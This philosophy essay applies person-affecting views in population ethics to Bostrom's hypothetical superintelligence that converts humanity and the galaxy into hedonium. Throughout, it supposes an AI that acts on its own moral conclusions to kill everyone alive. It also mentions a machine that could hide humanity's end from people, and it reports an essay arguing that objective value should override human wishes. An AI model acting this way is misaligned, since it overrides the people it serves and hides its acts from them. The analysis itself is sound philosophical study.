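# Person-affecting reasons for favoring existing humans over better-off possible beings

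## The choice a superintelligence might face

A person-affecting reason is based on an act being better or worse for a particular individual. Moral philosophers contrast such reasons with impersonal value, which is how good an outcome is as a whole, regardless of who benefits or whether it is better for anyone. The two rarely diverge in ordinary decisions, because what improves the world usually improves it for somebody, but they do diverge when a choice affects who will exist. If someone wiped out one population and created a much happier one, the outcome might be impersonally better, but it would be worse for everyone alive at the time of the choice.

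The philosopher Nick Bostrom described such a case in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far exceed humans in almost every kind of thinking. Suppose the makers of such a machine instruct it to do what is morally right, and that this means producing as much pleasure as possible. Because human beings are not an efficient way to produce pleasure, the machine might correctly conclude that it ought to take apart humanity and everything humanity uses, and build something that experiences more pleasure. Moral views differ on whether existing people have a moral claim against being replaced.

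### Two instructions

Bostrom thought it hopeless to write out human values directly in code. He also thought present moral beliefs probably contain serious mistakes, which nobody should want a machine to make permanent. For both reasons, he favored indirect instructions, which describe what the machine should aim at and leave it to work out the content.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as the goal for an advanced AI. It is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown together into the people they wish to be, so far as their wishes would then agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* specifies that these are the wishes of currently existing humans. Beings who might exist later get a say only if the people alive now would, on reflection, want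 to give them one.

In chapter 13 Bostrom discusses two instructions that explicitly refer to morality. One is the rightness target ("moral rightness" in the book), which tells the machine to do what is morally right and to use its superior intellect to find out what that is. With this target, nobody has to decide whose wishes count or how much agreement among them is enough, and the machine would act well even if humanity's considered wishes turned out to be odious. If there is no moral truth to find, a fallback clause could have the machine carry out the extrapolated volition or shut itself down. But what is right may be very bad for people. KatjaGrace (2015), in *Superintelligence 24*, a post for an online reading group on the book, wrote that if there are objective moral truths, this target is better than extrapolated volition, "though may be terrible for us".

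Under the permissibility target ("moral permissibility"), the machine works out which of its available actions are morally permissible and, from those, takes one that humanity's extrapolated volition would prefer. It shuts down in a controlled way if the instruction has no definite meaning, if moral realism is false, or if people acted impermissibly in building a machine with this goal. Choosing this target over the rightness target to spare humans a demanding morality is the permissibility hedge.

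How much the hedge helps depends on which moral theory is true. If an action is permissible whenever it respects a few basic constraints, a vast range of futures stays open, and humanity's wishes largely determine which one is chosen. But if only the action with the best consequences is permissible, the sorting step may leave a single option, so humanity would have no choice to make.

The rightness target also has a complication, which Bostrom discusses in a note. Several actions might be right, in the sense of permissible, while one of them is morally better than the rest. He mentions that the machine could then pick either the best action or the one that humanity's extrapolated volition prefers. The second option makes the rightness target hardly distinguishable from the permissibility target, so comparing the two is worthwhile only if the rightness target means that the machine does the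 morally best thing.

### Hedonium and the Milky Way

Bostrom's example assumes that hedonistic consequentialism is true and that the machine knows it. He defines this as the theory that an action is right, and also permissible, if and only if no other feasible action would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. An action that produces even a slightly smaller balance than the best one is neither right nor permissible, so a machine that aims to do what is right has the same options as one that aims to do what is permissible.

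In *Science AMA series*, an online question-and-answer session, Bostrom describes hedonium as matter in the best configuration for generating pleasurable experience. To make it, a machine might first produce computronium, matter in the best configuration for computation, and use that to run digital minds in states of euphoria. A superintelligence that could do this and aimed only to maximize pleasure would convert the whole accessible universe into hedonium. Even if it bore people no ill will, they would die because their bodies and surroundings contain matter that would yield more pleasure in another arrangement. The machine would not preserve them as simulations either, since simulating an existing human brain is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure. Bostrom says only that our deaths are a likely consequence, but on his assumptions it is hard to see why the machine would make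 an exception for us.

The people alive now would also lose more than the rest of a normal human life. A friendly superintelligence could presumably give them far longer and richer lives than anyone has had, and Bostrom counts those lives as part of their loss.

Bostrom then offers an alternative in which the machine converts everything except a small preserve, say the Milky Way, which it leaves for humans and other animals to live in and develop as they like. A hundred billion galaxies would still be used to produce pleasure. The result would be nearly as good "in fractional terms", and the people alive now would keep their lives. Bostrom is inclined to prefer this option. He accepts that the preserve is impermissible under hedonistic consequentialism, so somebody who prefers it does not put acting permissibly above everything else.

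Bentham's Bulldog (2026) also supports dividing space in this way. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* argues that humans should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reason about ethics and act on their conclusions. Part of the case is a deal, very close to Bostrom's preserve, in which current values govern the nearby region of space while distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. But the essay holds that when what people want conflicts outright with what is objectively valuable, what is objectively valuable should win on standard views.

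Bostrom's two outcomes leave out the possibility that humans give up nothing, so it helps to have three options, called Convert, Preserve and Keep.

| Option | The people alive now | The Milky Way | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert | die | becomes hedonium | becomes hedonium |
| Preserve | live on | stays with humans | becomes hedonium |
| Keep | live on | humans decide | humans decide |

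Keep puts humans in charge of every galaxy but leaves open what they do with them. They might fill the galaxies with cities, leave them empty or turn most of them into hedonium after all. The last option is less far-fetched than it sounds. As KatjaGrace points out, an AI that carries out people's extrapolated wishes would care about objective morality, and try to find out what it is, to the extent that people care about it.

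About 8 billion people are alive now. In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, a blog post on Bostrom's preserve, Haggstrom (2014) supposes that a preserved Milky Way might hold 10^24 sentient beings, thriving in a way that could last for trillions of years. A Milky Way converted to hedonium might hold 10^45 beings who are happier still, for a comparable time. Both figures are illustrations, which Haggstrom introduces with "say" and does not derive. What follows depends on the large gaps between the numbers, not on the exact exponents. For every being in the preserve there would be 10^21 in the hedonium, and for every person alive today there would be more than a hundred trillion beings in the preserve.

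If each of the other hundred billion galaxies also holds 10^45 beings, choosing Preserve gives up only about one part in a hundred billion of the total, but that is still 10^45 very happy lives. Haggstrom objects that this absolute loss is the one that counts morally.

These figures rest on the stipulation that hedonium is a population of separate beings, each with a life that goes well. That fits Bostrom's talk of digital minds in euphoria, but "matter that generates pleasure" could also describe a stream of pleasant experience that belongs to nobody. If hedonium were like that, it would contain no individual for whom Convert could be better, and person-affecting reasons would favor the humans almost by default. The problem is harder, and more interesting, if we grant that hedonium contains somebody.

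### Where the case for Convert comes from

Hedonistic consequentialism runs several claims together, and the replies to Convert differ in which claim they reject.

The central one for present purposes is the total view: one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains a greater sum of well-being. To compare Convert with Preserve on this view, leave out the other galaxies, which are the same in both. Let *h* be the average lifetime well-being of a being in the preserve and *k* the average for a being in the hedonium. Convert is better if

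10^45 × *k* > 10^24 × *h*,

which holds unless a life in the preserve is at least 10^21 times as good as a life in the hedonium. By stipulation it is not even as good. Suppose someone counts only the 8 billion existing people on the human side and imagines splendid futures for them. To tip the balance, each of those futures would have to contain more than 10^35 times the well-being of a hedonium life. So the total view does not make this a close call, and a more generous picture of what humans might become does not rescue them.

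A second claim is that well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of suffering. Many people reject it, and one commenter under Haggstrom's post rejects the whole discussion on that ground. But giving up the claim probably does little to help the humans. Even if knowledge, friendship or achievement also make a life go well, a machine that can design minds from scratch could presumably design some that get more of these things out of a given amount of matter than people do. The difficulty therefore extends beyond hedonism, which *Superintelligence* uses as its illustration. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* introduces the term super-beneficiary for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources, whatever well-being turns out to be. Such digital minds could make the world more valuable from an impartial point of view, and the paper adds that they could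 also make common moral norms much more demanding for existing beings.

Replacing the total view with a similar theory does not help much either. Bentham's Bulldog mentions critical-level theories, on which an extra happy life makes the outcome better only if its well-being exceeds some threshold. These theories differ seriously from the total view when the added lives are barely worth living, but hedonium beings are euphoric. Unless the threshold is extraordinarily high, their well-being exceeds it, and Convert is still the best option.

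A person-affecting view departs more radically from the total view because it compares outcomes by whether they are better or worse for individuals. Narrow versions cover only how the same individuals fare in each outcome, while wide versions also include the difference between one individual's life and the life of another who would exist instead.

The remaining claim is that the right action is always the one with the best outcome. The total view is only about which outcomes are better, so someone could accept all the arithmetic above and still think it would be wrong for the machine to bring about the best outcome. There might be a constraint, a moral rule against doing certain things to a person even when they would lead to a better outcome. There might also be a prerogative, a moral permission to favor one's own life and concerns over the best outcome. Someone could accept either idea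 and still agree that a universe of hedonium would be better.

### Existing, necessary and merely possible

Person-affecting reasons apply to a being according to how its existence depends on the choice, not whether it is human or machine.

Existing people are those alive when the choice is made. Necessary people are those who exist at some time whichever option is chosen. The two groups overlap heavily but are not identical. If a town council is choosing between two sites for a school, and a woman will conceive the same child next month whichever site it picks, that child does not exist yet but is a necessary person with respect to the council's decision. Merely possible beings are those who will exist only if one particular option is chosen.

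Bostrom makes a similar distinction in his next chapter. To evaluate a policy from what he calls the person-affecting perspective, we ask whether it is in the interest of creatures who already exist or who will come to exist regardless of the policy. This includes existing and necessary people but excludes anyone whose existence depends on the decision.

In the example, all 8 billion existing people are also necessary people, since they exist at the moment of choice whichever option is chosen. If the machine works fast, hardly anyone else is necessary, because Convert allows few further births. The 10^45 beings in a converted Milky Way are merely possible because they exist only under Convert (setting aside that humans under Keep might create the same ones). The hedonium in the other galaxies is harder to classify. If the machine makes the same beings there under Convert and Preserve, their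 existence doesn't depend on which of those two it picks, but it does depend on humans not getting everything. Labels like "necessary" are relative to a set of options, which is easy to forget when a third option is added.

At most 8 billion of the 10^24 beings in the preserve are people alive today, even if they all live for billions of years. That is fewer than one in a hundred trillion. The rest are descendants, posthumans, animals and any other beings the civilizations of the Milky Way produce, and they will never exist if the machine chooses Convert. So nearly everyone for whose sake one might want to save the galaxy is merely possible, like the beings in the hedonium.

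This makes humanity harder to defend than it first appears. Someone who sets aside the hedonium beings because they are merely possible must set aside possible future humans for the same reason. That leaves the interests of 8 billion existing people in not dying and in the long lives they might have had. Those interests are weighty, but satisfying them may not require a galaxy. Someone who instead appeals to the trillions of years of human flourishing that Convert would prevent is counting merely possible beings, and the hedonium would contain 10^21 times as many of them. One could hold that possible humans count and possible hedonium beings do not, but that is a preference for a species or a way of life rather than a person-affecting reason, and it needs its own defense.

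If morality requires Convert, both instructions lead to it, and the permissibility hedge protects nobody. If morality forbids Convert, a machine with either instruction will refrain. The hedge saves the people it was meant to save only if Convert is the best thing to do but not required. The question for each moral view is therefore whether Convert is required, optional or forbidden.

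## Whether creating a happy being benefits anyone, and whether it can offset harm

The most direct person-affecting objection to Convert is that it kills 8 billion people for the sake of beings who would have lost nothing if the machine had never made them. In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson summarized the attitude behind this objection: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls this our most common intuition and shares it, but ultimately rejects it as a claim about what is good.

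### The argument and its premises

Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, separates two claims that together turn the slogan into an argument. Put in terms of what is worse, it goes like this:

1. One outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone.
2. Never existing is not worse for anyone than existing with a good life.
3. So failing to create happy beings does not make an outcome worse, as long as it leaves nobody else worse off.

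Claim 1 is the person-affecting restriction. The usual argument for claim 2 is that one outcome can be better for a person than another only if that person exists in both. If existing were better for you than never existing, then never existing would have been worse for you, but you would not have been there to be worse off. Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, illustrates this with an old Yiddish joke in which one person says life is so terrible that it would be better never to have been born, and the other answers that not one in ten thousand is so lucky.

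Preserve is far better than Convert for the 8 billion. It is not worse for the 10^45 beings whom Convert would put in the Milky Way, because they never exist under Preserve. Since nobody is better off under Convert, the restriction implies that Convert cannot be the better outcome. Nearly all of the 10^24 beings in the preserve would never exist under Convert, so Convert is not worse for them either. The case for saving the galaxy therefore rests entirely on the 8 billion.

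This doesn't yet show that Convert is the worse outcome, because the restriction only specifies when an outcome cannot be worse. To show that it is worse, we also need the principle that an outcome is worse if it is worse for some people and better for nobody. A popular way of spelling out neutrality violates this principle, even though it may seem obvious.

A more immediate problem appears if we replace the happy beings with miserable ones. Suppose a machine could fill a spare galaxy with minds in constant agony. If never existing can't be better or worse for anyone, these minds are no worse off than if the machine had left the galaxy empty. The restriction then implies that the galaxy of agony is no worse than the empty one. McMahan (2009), in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, accepts that such a life is bad for whoever has it without being worse for them than nothing,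 and concludes that the reason not to create it must be impersonal. Almost everyone thinks there is such a reason, so at least one premise has to change. (The restriction also runs into the non-identity problem, which arises when a choice determines which of two people will exist.)

In *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, Nebel explores a revised claim about never existing, which he calls asymmetric comparativism. It holds that a miserable life is worse for a person than never existing, but a happy life is not better. This would support the humans' case, since the agony would be worse for its victims and the hedonium would still be better for nobody. Nebel explains the asymmetry by starting from a similar one about early death and using the idea that some things are good only if a condition is met.

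### Good for someone without being better

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit considered a couple who might have a Happy Child, whose life would be well worth living. In a passage that Frick quotes, Parfit grants that having this child would be good for the child, but that not having him would not be bad for him.

*Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives* (McMahan 2013) builds on the same thought. McMahan holds that coming into existence is good for a person if the good things in their life more than compensate for the bad, and that we can establish this without comparing the life to anything. He calls this good an existential benefit. An ordinary benefit goes to someone whose existence doesn't depend on the act. A surgeon who saves a child gives an ordinary benefit, while the parents who conceived the child gave an existential one. McMahan argues that there is a moral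 reason to give existential benefits, so he has to ask whether that reason could ever outweigh the reason to save existing people's lives.

This reply does not dispute the premise about never existing. It challenges the restriction instead. If life would be good for each of the 10^45 hedonium beings that Convert would create, it seems arbitrary to let only "better for" and "worse for" affect the value of outcomes. Frick calls a version of this challenge the Objection from Benefit. We save people's lives because living longer is good for them, so why is there no similar reason to give somebody a life?

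In his 2009 paper, McMahan points out that when someone decides whether to create a person, no one exists, or will exist anyway, for whose sake they could do it. He therefore classifies any reason to create the person as impersonal, even though the life would be good for that person. If he is right, the hedonium beings have no person-affecting claim to exist. But the machine may still have an impersonal reason to create them, and impersonal value was the original threat to the humans.

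Thornley reports conflicting intuitions about creating happy people. Future lives could contain the joy, knowledge, achievement and love that make our own lives valuable. But if we decline to create somebody, no existing person is worse off, so it looks like a victimless crime. Thornley thinks these first impressions balance out, and concludes on other grounds that we are required to create people with good lives when all else is equal. He thinks it plausibly follows that governments should do more to prevent human extinction. This gives little support for favoring the humans in Bostrom's example, since a reason of the same kind favors the far more numerous hedonium beings.

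Chappell, in *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, suggests that we have no duty to procreate because such a duty would be too demanding, not because new lives lack value. Pregnancy alone is arguably more demanding than donating a kidney. This weakens some of the evidence for neutrality, since our intuitions come from a world in which somebody has to carry and raise each child. Minds manufactured by a machine would not require this. Convert would impose a much heavier burden on the people it kills. Perhaps morality can't demand that of them, but someone who says so is defending a prerogative rather than neutrality.

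### Reasons that depend on somebody existing

Most people think there is a strong moral reason not to create someone whose life would be miserable, but no moral reason to create someone just because their life would be happy. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. Frick distinguishes this version, about reasons, from one about value, in which a miserable life makes the world worse but a happy life does not make it better. Either version gives the machine a case against creating the galaxy of agony but no case for creating the hedonium, if someone can justify treating happiness and misery so differently.

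Frick thinks earlier attempts failed because they were based on the assumption that well-being is something to promote, so that more of it is always an improvement. He compares creating people with making promises. You have a reason not to make a promise you won't be able to keep, but no reason to make one just because you could keep it. Your reasons to keep a promise depend on there being somebody you made it to, and Frick thinks reasons to benefit people likewise depend on there being somebody to benefit.

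He argues that people's well-being matters only because people themselves matter, and that a person matters because of properties she has, such as having a good of her own and being able to choose ends. Somebody who never exists has no properties. If a person exists and isn't happy, her lack of happiness is a moral concern. If she never exists, it is still true that she isn't happy, but there is no one whose moral status makes this a concern. If we had a reason to create her, our failure to do so would be a concern, so we have no such reason.

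The reason against creating misery comes from what Frick calls the Threshold Requirement, a moral reason to ensure that, if you create a person, her life is at least worth living. The reason is to make that whole conditional true, so you can comply either by giving the new person a life worth living or by creating nobody. When any child you had would be miserable, you can comply only by creating nobody, so you have a reason not to have the child. When the child would be happy, creating nobody still complies, so you have no reason to have the child. Frick rejects the alternative reading, on which you acquire the reason only if you create the person, because the reason would then come too late to count against creating somebody whose misery nothing could prevent.

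In Convert, the 8 billion exist, so the machine has reasons to benefit them and not to harm them, but neither the hedonium beings nor the possible descendants give it any reason to create them. Frick also argues that the asymmetry is compatible with moral concern for humanity's long-term survival, though that concern can't be based on the welfare of people who would never live. The published version, *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (Frick 2020), presents the theory as a middle way between narrow person-affecting theories and totalist or wide ones.

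Frick's argument depends on the claim that well-being matters only because people do. He acknowledges that his account of conditional reasons has an asymmetry built into it and would beg the question without a separate argument. But somebody who favors creating happy people can accept the claim about well-being. If the possible person exists and is happy, she matters, and her happiness is good because she matters. Frick gives grounds for thinking that we fail nobody by not creating her. It is less clear that this removes every reason to prefer the world in which she exists.

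*Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Frick makes three conceptual errors. One is conflating two distinctions when he contrasts reasons about states of affairs with reasons about individuals. In *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Bykvist and Campbell (2025) also criticize his account but consider it more plausible than its predecessors.

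### What the goods in a new life can offset

McMahan pointed out in 2009 that the asymmetry faces a puzzle because even a very good life contains some pain. If the bad things in a prospective life are a reason not to create it, and the good things count for nothing, then there is a reason not to create almost anyone, even a child who would have a wonderful life with the occasional toothache, and every couple would need a justification for having children.

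To avoid this, the good things in a life must count in some way, and McMahan distinguishes two ways. A good has a reason-giving function if it is a reason to create the life that contains it. It has a canceling function if it weighs against the bad things in that life and stops them from being a reason not to create the life. The asymmetry requires that the goods in a new life cancel without giving reasons, however far they exceed the bads. McMahan finds this "strikingly ad hoc" and says he doesn't know why goods would have one function and lack the other. People who accept Frick's theory can reply that a life with enough good in it meets the Threshold Requirement, and that meeting the requirement is not a reason to create the life.

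On McMahan's description of common sense, the goods in a person's life can cancel only the bads in that same life. The pleasures of a hedonium being could make up for any pains that being suffers, but not for the death of a human, who gets none of the pleasure. On this version of the asymmetry, 10^45 euphoric lives give the machine no reason to choose Convert and do not weaken the reasons against it.

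Pummer takes a similar view in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*. Suffering in a new life gives a requiring reason against creating that life, which can make creating it wrong. Happiness gives only a permitting reason in favor, which can make creating the life permissible but never obligatory. If the happiness of hedonium beings justifies only exposing those same beings to some suffering, it doesn't justify harming existing people. But if it can also justify harm to others, 10^45 permitting reasons would presumably make Convert optional.

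### Greedy neutrality

So far neutrality has mostly been about reasons, but Broome asks whether it can be true about value. He calls adding a person neutral if the resulting world is neither better nor worse than one that lacks her but is otherwise the same. This is supposed to hold across a range of levels of well-being, not just at one exact level.

If adding a person is neutral, that can't mean the new world is exactly as good as the old one. *Neutrality and Longtermism*, a handout by Steele, gives an example with two people at well-being levels 2 and 3. One outcome adds a third person at level 4, and another adds the same person at level 5. If each addition left the world exactly as good as before, the two enlarged worlds would be equally good. But the one with the person at level 5 is better, because it is better for her and the same for everyone else. Broome therefore tries treating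 the enlarged worlds as incommensurate with the original, meaning neither better, nor worse, nor equally good.

The problem arises when we combine a neutral addition with a harm. In the table, the man's lifespans under A and C come from Broome, and the other figures are illustrative.

| Outcome | The man lives | The woman lives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 years | never exists |
| B | 80 years | 40 years |
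| C | 60 years | 65 years |

B adds a neutral life to A, so B is not worse than A. B and C contain the same two people, and C has more years in total, shared more equally, so suppose that C is better than B. Then C cannot be worse than A, because if A were better than C, it would also be better than B. But C differs from A only in that the man loses twenty years and a neutral life is added. A bad change plus a neutral change ought to be bad, so C ought to be worse than A. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy because adding a neutral life can cancel a harm. Similar examples show that it can also cancel a benefit.

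The same steps work for Convert. If we leave out the possible descendants, Preserve contains the 8 billion and nobody else in the Milky Way. In an in-between outcome, the 8 billion live on and the 10^45 beings also exist, with mildly pleasant lives. If adding them is neutral, this outcome is not worse than Preserve. Convert contains the same individuals, but the 8 billion die early and the 10^45 go from mild pleasure to euphoria. Anyone willing to add up gains and losses will call that an improvement. So Convert is not worse than Preserve, even though it kills everybody alive and is better for no one than Preserve. Neutrality therefore violates the obvious-sounding principle from earlier.

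The example assumes that euphoric lives are still inside the neutral range. Steele attributes to Wlodek Rabinowicz a more moderate version of totalism that has a neutral range. If that range has an upper limit and euphoric lives exceed it, adding them is good, and Convert may be better than Preserve. The case for preserving the humans is therefore strongest if the range has no upper limit, but even then Convert is no worse than Preserve.

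Broome's example is global warming, which he expects to kill tens of millions of people. He also expects it to change the size of the population by many more, because each death or migration alters a whole line of descendants. If those changes are neutral in the greedy sense, they will probably cancel the badness of the killing, making global warming neutral overall. He considers this absurd and gives up neutrality about value, concluding that there is at most one neutral level and that adding any life above it makes the world better.

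One can resist this argument by denying that the comparisons fit together as Broome assumes. Frick, for example, defends the asymmetry about value by arguing that how two outcomes compare can depend on which other outcomes are available. If so, we might not be able to use the in-between outcome, which the machine can't choose, to compare Convert and Preserve. The drawback is that we can no longer rank two futures once and for all.

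Broome allows that part of the intuition might still hold as a claim about responsibility. A couple might do nothing wrong by not having a child, even if having one would make the world better. If something similar is true of the machine, Convert could be the better outcome without being required. What the machine owes to existing people would then determine whether Convert is optional or forbidden.

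### How small the weight would have to be

Many people will want a compromise in which new lives count for something, but less than existing ones. Frick describes a weak version of the asymmetry, in which we have some reason to create happy lives, but a much weaker one than our reason to give existing people equivalent benefits. McMahan (2024), in a comment on an article by Christopher Belshaw, argues that we do have a reason to create well-off individuals, though it is weaker than our reason not to create equally badly-off ones. Such compromises are attractive in ordinary cases. For example, a hospital that can either save a patient or fund one fertility treatment could give the new life a tenth of the weight of the patient's life, and so save the patient.

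With Bostrom's numbers the compromise fails. Let losing their life count 1 for each of the 8 billion existing people, and let each of the 10^45 new lives count *w*. Convert wins if

10^45 × *w* > 8 × 10^9,

which means that *w* only has to exceed 8 × 10^-36. If we also count the longer lives that existing people might have had, the loss is larger.

| What each existing person loses | Convert wins if *w* exceeds |
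|---|---|
| 1 | 8 × 10^-36 |
| 10^9 (a billion) | 8 × 10^-27 |
| 10^18 (a billion billion) | 8 × 10^-18 |

Suppose we nearly ignore the hedonium beings and count each new life as one trillionth of a trillionth of a lost life. This is still about 125 times too much weight to save the humans, even if each human stands to lose a billion times more than an ordinary life. It is hard to think of a principle that would make new lives matter, but only to the degree of 10^-27.

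A discount for time does eventually reach such numbers. At 1 percent a year, a life that starts about 8,100 years from now counts for less than 8 × 10^-36 of one that starts today. Broome objects that this fix is opportunistic, because the difficulty comes from changes in population rather than the passage of time, and discounting would not help if the population changed very fast. A superintelligence might change it that fast. If the 10^45 beings were spread evenly over a hundred billion stars, the solar system alone would hold 10^34 of them, and Convert would win there once *w* exceeded 8 × 10^-25. If the superintelligence created those 10^34 beings within a century, a 1 percent annual discount would still leave each life with more than a third of its weight.

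The same calculation may apply to someone who thinks new lives count for nothing but isn't certain. If they treat a small chance that new lives count fully as equivalent to a small weight, a probability of 10^-26 is enough to favor Convert, even when each human stands to lose a billion times the value of an ordinary life. This way of handling moral uncertainty is controversial, and although the machine in the example knows which theory is true, the people who write its instructions don't.

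### Zero weight, priority and ceilings

If new lives have any fixed weight that someone would propose for other reasons, they outweigh the interests of existing humans. Three kinds of view avoid this by preventing new lives from adding up without limit against existing humans.

The simplest view gives happy new lives a weight of exactly zero. An obvious objection is that trillions of years of flourishing would then be no better, for the sake of those who would enjoy it, than an empty universe. A less obvious problem arises if miserable new lives still count fully against an outcome and happy lives can't offset the misery of others. Under Preserve, humans develop their galaxy as they like, so some of the 10^24 beings there will probably have miserable lives, while the hedonium contains no misery. If each miserable life counts as much as one lost life, Preserve comes out worse than Convert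 once more than about 8 in 10^15 of its inhabitants are miserable. If each existing person stands to lose a billion times more, the threshold is still only 8 in a million.

So a view that gives no weight to the happiness of new lives can still recommend Convert, to prevent misery. Frick argues that the asymmetry does not commit us to anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to have children, but his defense would have to work for 10^24 lives at once. The alternative is to ignore miserable new lives too, which brings back the galaxy of agony problem.

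Strict priority for the living treats new lives as a tiebreaker. The machine first considers what is best for existing people, and considers new lives only when choosing among options that are equally good for them. This rules out Convert at the first step. Hedonium still counts as an improvement in galaxies that no living person has any use for, so strict priority seems to fit Preserve well.

The problem is that tiny interests of the living outweigh everything else. If one person alive today would get an extra minute's amusement from a second galaxy, the machine must leave it to the humans and forgo 10^45 euphoric lives. Among 8 billion people, somebody is likely to want each additional galaxy, so Preserve tends to turn into Keep. We could limit priority to serious losses, such as death. But then no number of happy lives could outweigh a loss just above the threshold, even though enough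 of them could outweigh a slightly smaller loss just below it.

Who has priority also changes over time, since different people are alive at different times. Broome similarly objects that if we discount from the standpoint of the present, an act that is best by today's standards might be one we should later undo, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

Finally, the total impersonal value of happy lives could approach a maximum *M* as their number grows, while the losses of existing people count separately and in full. If *M* is less than what the 8 billion stand to lose, no number of new lives can justify Convert.

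Even a higher ceiling may be enough in Bostrom's case, because under Preserve the other galaxies already contain about 10^56 happy beings. Suppose *n* happy lives are worth *M* × *n* / (*n* + *c*), where *M* is the ceiling and *c* is the number of lives at which the value reaches half of it. If *M* and *c* are both a trillion, converting the Milky Way as well adds only about 10^-43, in units where a lost human life counts as 1. This would also answer Haggstrom's objection to the preserve, because giving up 10^45 very happy lives would hardly reduce the value of an outcome that already contains so many others.

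It is strange, though, that the value of creating a happy being should depend on how many others exist in galaxies it will never contact. If the badness of miserable lives has a ceiling too, adding another galaxy of agony to a universe that already has many makes the outcome almost no worse. If it has no ceiling, a large enough population is bad overall even when only a small fixed share of its members are miserable. Suppose happiness can add at most a trillion to the value of an outcome, and each miserable life subtracts 1. If one life in a billion is miserable, the 10^24 lives in the preserve would include 10^15 miserable ones, which is a thousand times more than all the happiness in the universe could offset.

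## Narrow views: counting only the people who exist anyway

Narrow views exclude merely possible beings from the calculation, rather than limiting their influence with small weights or ceilings. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley calls the excluded people "extra" and describes several ways to decide who they are. Presentism counts only people alive at the time of the choice. Necessitarianism counts only necessary people, those who exist at some time whatever the machine chooses. Actualism counts only people who exist or will exist in the actual world.

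Suppose a company is deciding whether to bury waste that will leak in thirty years and poison a village. A couple there will conceive a daughter next year whatever the company does. Under presentism, her interests don't count because she isn't alive yet, but they do count under necessitarianism and actualism. Now suppose the couple will have her only if the burial site gives the father a job. She is then not a necessary person, so under necessitarianism her poisoning doesn't matter. Under actualism it matters if the company goes ahead, because then she will actually exist.

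| View | Whose well-being counts | Convert compared with Preserve | Preserve compared with Keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | people alive now | Convert is worse | no difference if people alive now lose nothing |
| Necessitarianism | people who exist under all three options | Convert is worse | no difference if those people lose nothing |
| Actualism | people who do or will exist | depends on what the machine chooses | depends on what the machine chooses |

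### Presentism and necessitarianism

On both presentism and necessitarianism, Convert is the worst of the three options, because the 8 billion existing people would lose everything and the 10^45 beings in a converted Milky Way don't count. But according to *Repugnance and replacement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, many consequentialist views, including many person-affecting ones, in principle endorse killing humans against their will and replacing them with far better-off beings. Presentism and narrow forms of necessitarianism are among the exceptions.

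Whether the machine may still choose Convert depends on how strictly the view excludes extra people. Thornley imagines lowering Nicholas's well-being from 100 to 99 in order to create Vivianne, who would be happy. On a hard person-affecting view, this is wrong however happy Vivianne would be. On a soft view, it is permissible if her life would be good enough, but never required. A hard version of necessitarianism therefore forbids Convert, while a soft version could make it optional, since 10^45 euphoric lives are presumably good enough.

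The earlier dilemma about misery applies here too. An asymmetric view, which counts miserable extra lives but not happy ones, may still rank Convert above a preserve with a few miserable inhabitants. A symmetric view, which counts neither, protects existing humans more reliably but gives no reason to object to the galaxy of agony. It also implies that Thornley's character Nikita acts wrongly when she imposes a small burden on existing people to prevent a huge number of awful lives.

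Neither presentism nor necessitarianism directly protects humans who have not yet been conceived. Suppose the machine gives all 8 billion existing people long and splendid lives in the Milky Way, prevents further births, and turns the galaxy into hedonium only when the last of them dies. For existing people this could be as good as Preserve, or better, because they wouldn't have to share the galaxy with descendants. The 10^24 beings who would have lived in the preserve are almost all extra, so on these views their absence is no loss.

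Parfit's *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* opens with a similar case. We discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that leaves us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when we die. Parfit asks whether that would be bad and whether we would have acted wrongly. If only existing people count, it is hard to see what the complaint could be, since they all got what they chose.

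Unlike presentism, necessitarianism counts some future people, but only those who would exist under all three options. A choice as large as the machine's changes who meets whom and when they have children, and a child conceived in a different month is a different child. Within a few generations, there would be hardly anyone extra for necessitarianism to count.

Existing people care about what happens after they die. Many want children, and many would be horrified to learn that humanity was about to end. These concerns give future humans some indirect protection, but how much depends on what makes a life go well. If people's lives go better when their wishes come true, then ending humanity is bad for anyone who wanted it to continue, even if they die first. If only experiences matter, as on the hedonism in Bostrom's example, the machine can avoid this harm by keeping people from finding out.

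Narrow views are also appealing partly because they exclude possible people. Thornley describes a donor who can spend $4,500 either on saving a child from malaria, which adds about 70 years of good life, or on raising humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival would lead to 10^17 further lives of 70 years each, spending the money on survival adds 700 years in expectation. Many people would still save the child. Narrow views explain this choice, since nearly all of the 700 years would go to people who might never exist.

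### What happens in distant galaxies

For existing people, Preserve and Keep differ only in who controls the other hundred billion galaxies. If existing people would lose nothing by giving those galaxies up, neither presentism nor necessitarianism gives the machine a reason to prefer one option to the other. On these views, the 10^56 happy beings out there don't count in favor of Preserve, so the machine might as well leave those galaxies dark. Someone who likes Bostrom's preserve because it is nearly as good overall as Convert is relying on impersonal value, not on a narrow view.

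Like strict priority for the living, a hard view requires Keep if existing people would lose anything at all. In an extreme example that Thornley credits to a referee, everyone alive will have a wonderful life regardless, but there will be no future generations unless one person endures the small pain of scratching a finger. On a hard view, that person must not accept the pain, however many wonderful lives depend on it, at least if only well-being is at stake.

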